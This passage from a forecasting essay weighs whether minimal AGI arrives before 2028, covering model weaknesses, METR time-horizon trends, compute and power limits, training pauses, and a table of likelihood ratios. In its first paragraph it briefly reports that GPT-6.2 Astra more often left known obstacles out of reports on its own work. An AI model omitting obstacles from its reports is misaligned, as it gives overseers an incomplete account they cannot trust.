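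Newer models aren't better at everything. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative. Yet he notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is the first model released by OpenAI to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It was also more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and a person who did that and often misunderstood requests would struggle to keep an office job.

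METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter less for minimal AGI than for automating research, because most adults couldn't design a useful AI test either.

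There is less direct evidence on learning after deployment, lasting memory and visual reasoning, and it is older. GPT-5's scores of zero for storing new memories and for visual reasoning date from 2025, and several generations of models have followed. Astra's results on unfamiliar games don't show whether it would remember a colleague's preference three weeks later. The companies have strong commercial reasons to solve memory, and a good solution could spread quickly, so a score of zero in 2025 doesn't mean that models will still score zero in 2027. But rapid progress in programming doesn't show that a solution is coming.

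A minimal AGI needs all four abilities, and this limits how confident a forecaster can be. If the chances of fixing them before 2028 were independent, Legg's 65% would require about 90% for each:

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Fixes for the four weaknesses aren't independent, because the same companies are working on all four. If one breakthrough fixed all of them or none, a 65% chance for each would be enough to match Legg's forecast. A forecaster who agrees with Legg should therefore put the chance of a fix by the end of 2027 at 65% or more for each weakness, and probably above 75% for most of them. I find that easier to believe for visual reasoning, where developers can generate endless training examples with known answers, than for learning a job over several months.

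### Reasons progress might slow

Much of the recent speed came from training models by reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024, and argued that this couldn't last. A company can increase its reinforcement learning tenfold without buying many more chips if it uses only 1% of its training computation that way, but not if it already uses half. The post expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The rate reported in November 2026 was one doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then, though the argument still applies to 2027.

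Chips and electricity also limit how many agents a company can run. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, up 62% from the month before. Twelve more months of growth at that rate would bring the figure to about $780,000 per researcher per day, so growth has to slow soon. Cheaper models will help. Staff clearly think the agents are worth their cost, since the median researcher in a survey would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them for three months.

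METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a shortage of better algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, which covers most of the time left before 2028. But METR changed its mind about these limits several times as more evidence came in, and says it isn't confident. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to any of these limits.

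Developers may also slow down on purpose. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the pauses don't seem to have delayed it much. A six-month pause in training would cause a longer delay, removing nearly half of the period between Legg's post and his deadline, or one and a half doublings at the four-month rate.

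In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Legg hasn't said whether his 65% forecast takes a possible pause into account. If it does, and he thinks there is a 10% chance of a pause long enough to rule out arrival before 2028, his forecast without such a pause is about 72% (0.65 / 0.9).

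### Observations that should change the forecast

The table lists results that could appear by mid-2027. Its likelihood ratios are rough judgements, and the other columns apply them to two starting probabilities, 30% and Legg's 65%. The ratios are largest for results that test a missing ability directly. Multiplying all the ratios together could overstate the evidence, because one good model could produce several of these results at once.

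| Observation by mid-2027 | Likelihood ratio | From 30% | From 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an outside trial, an AI learns an ordinary office job over several weeks as well as a typical new employee | 5 | 68% | 90% |
| A team searches for two months and finds only a handful of ordinary tasks that an AI fails | 4 | 63% | 88% |
| The best agent completes all three runs on 90% of ShellBench tasks | 2 | 46% | 79% |
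| The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks passes two hours | 1.7 | 42% | 76% |
| METR's 80% horizon passes a working week | 1.3 | 36% | 71% |
| AI proves another famous conjecture | 1.05 | 31% | 66% |
| METR's doubling time returns to seven months | 0.7 | 23% | 57% |
| The best agent still completes all three runs on fewer than 60% of ShellBench tasks | 0.5 | 18% | 48% |
| The leading companies stop training new models for six months | 0.4 | 15% | 43% |
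| Trials lasting several weeks show that the best AI still doesn't retain what colleagues teach it | 0.25 | 10% | 32% |
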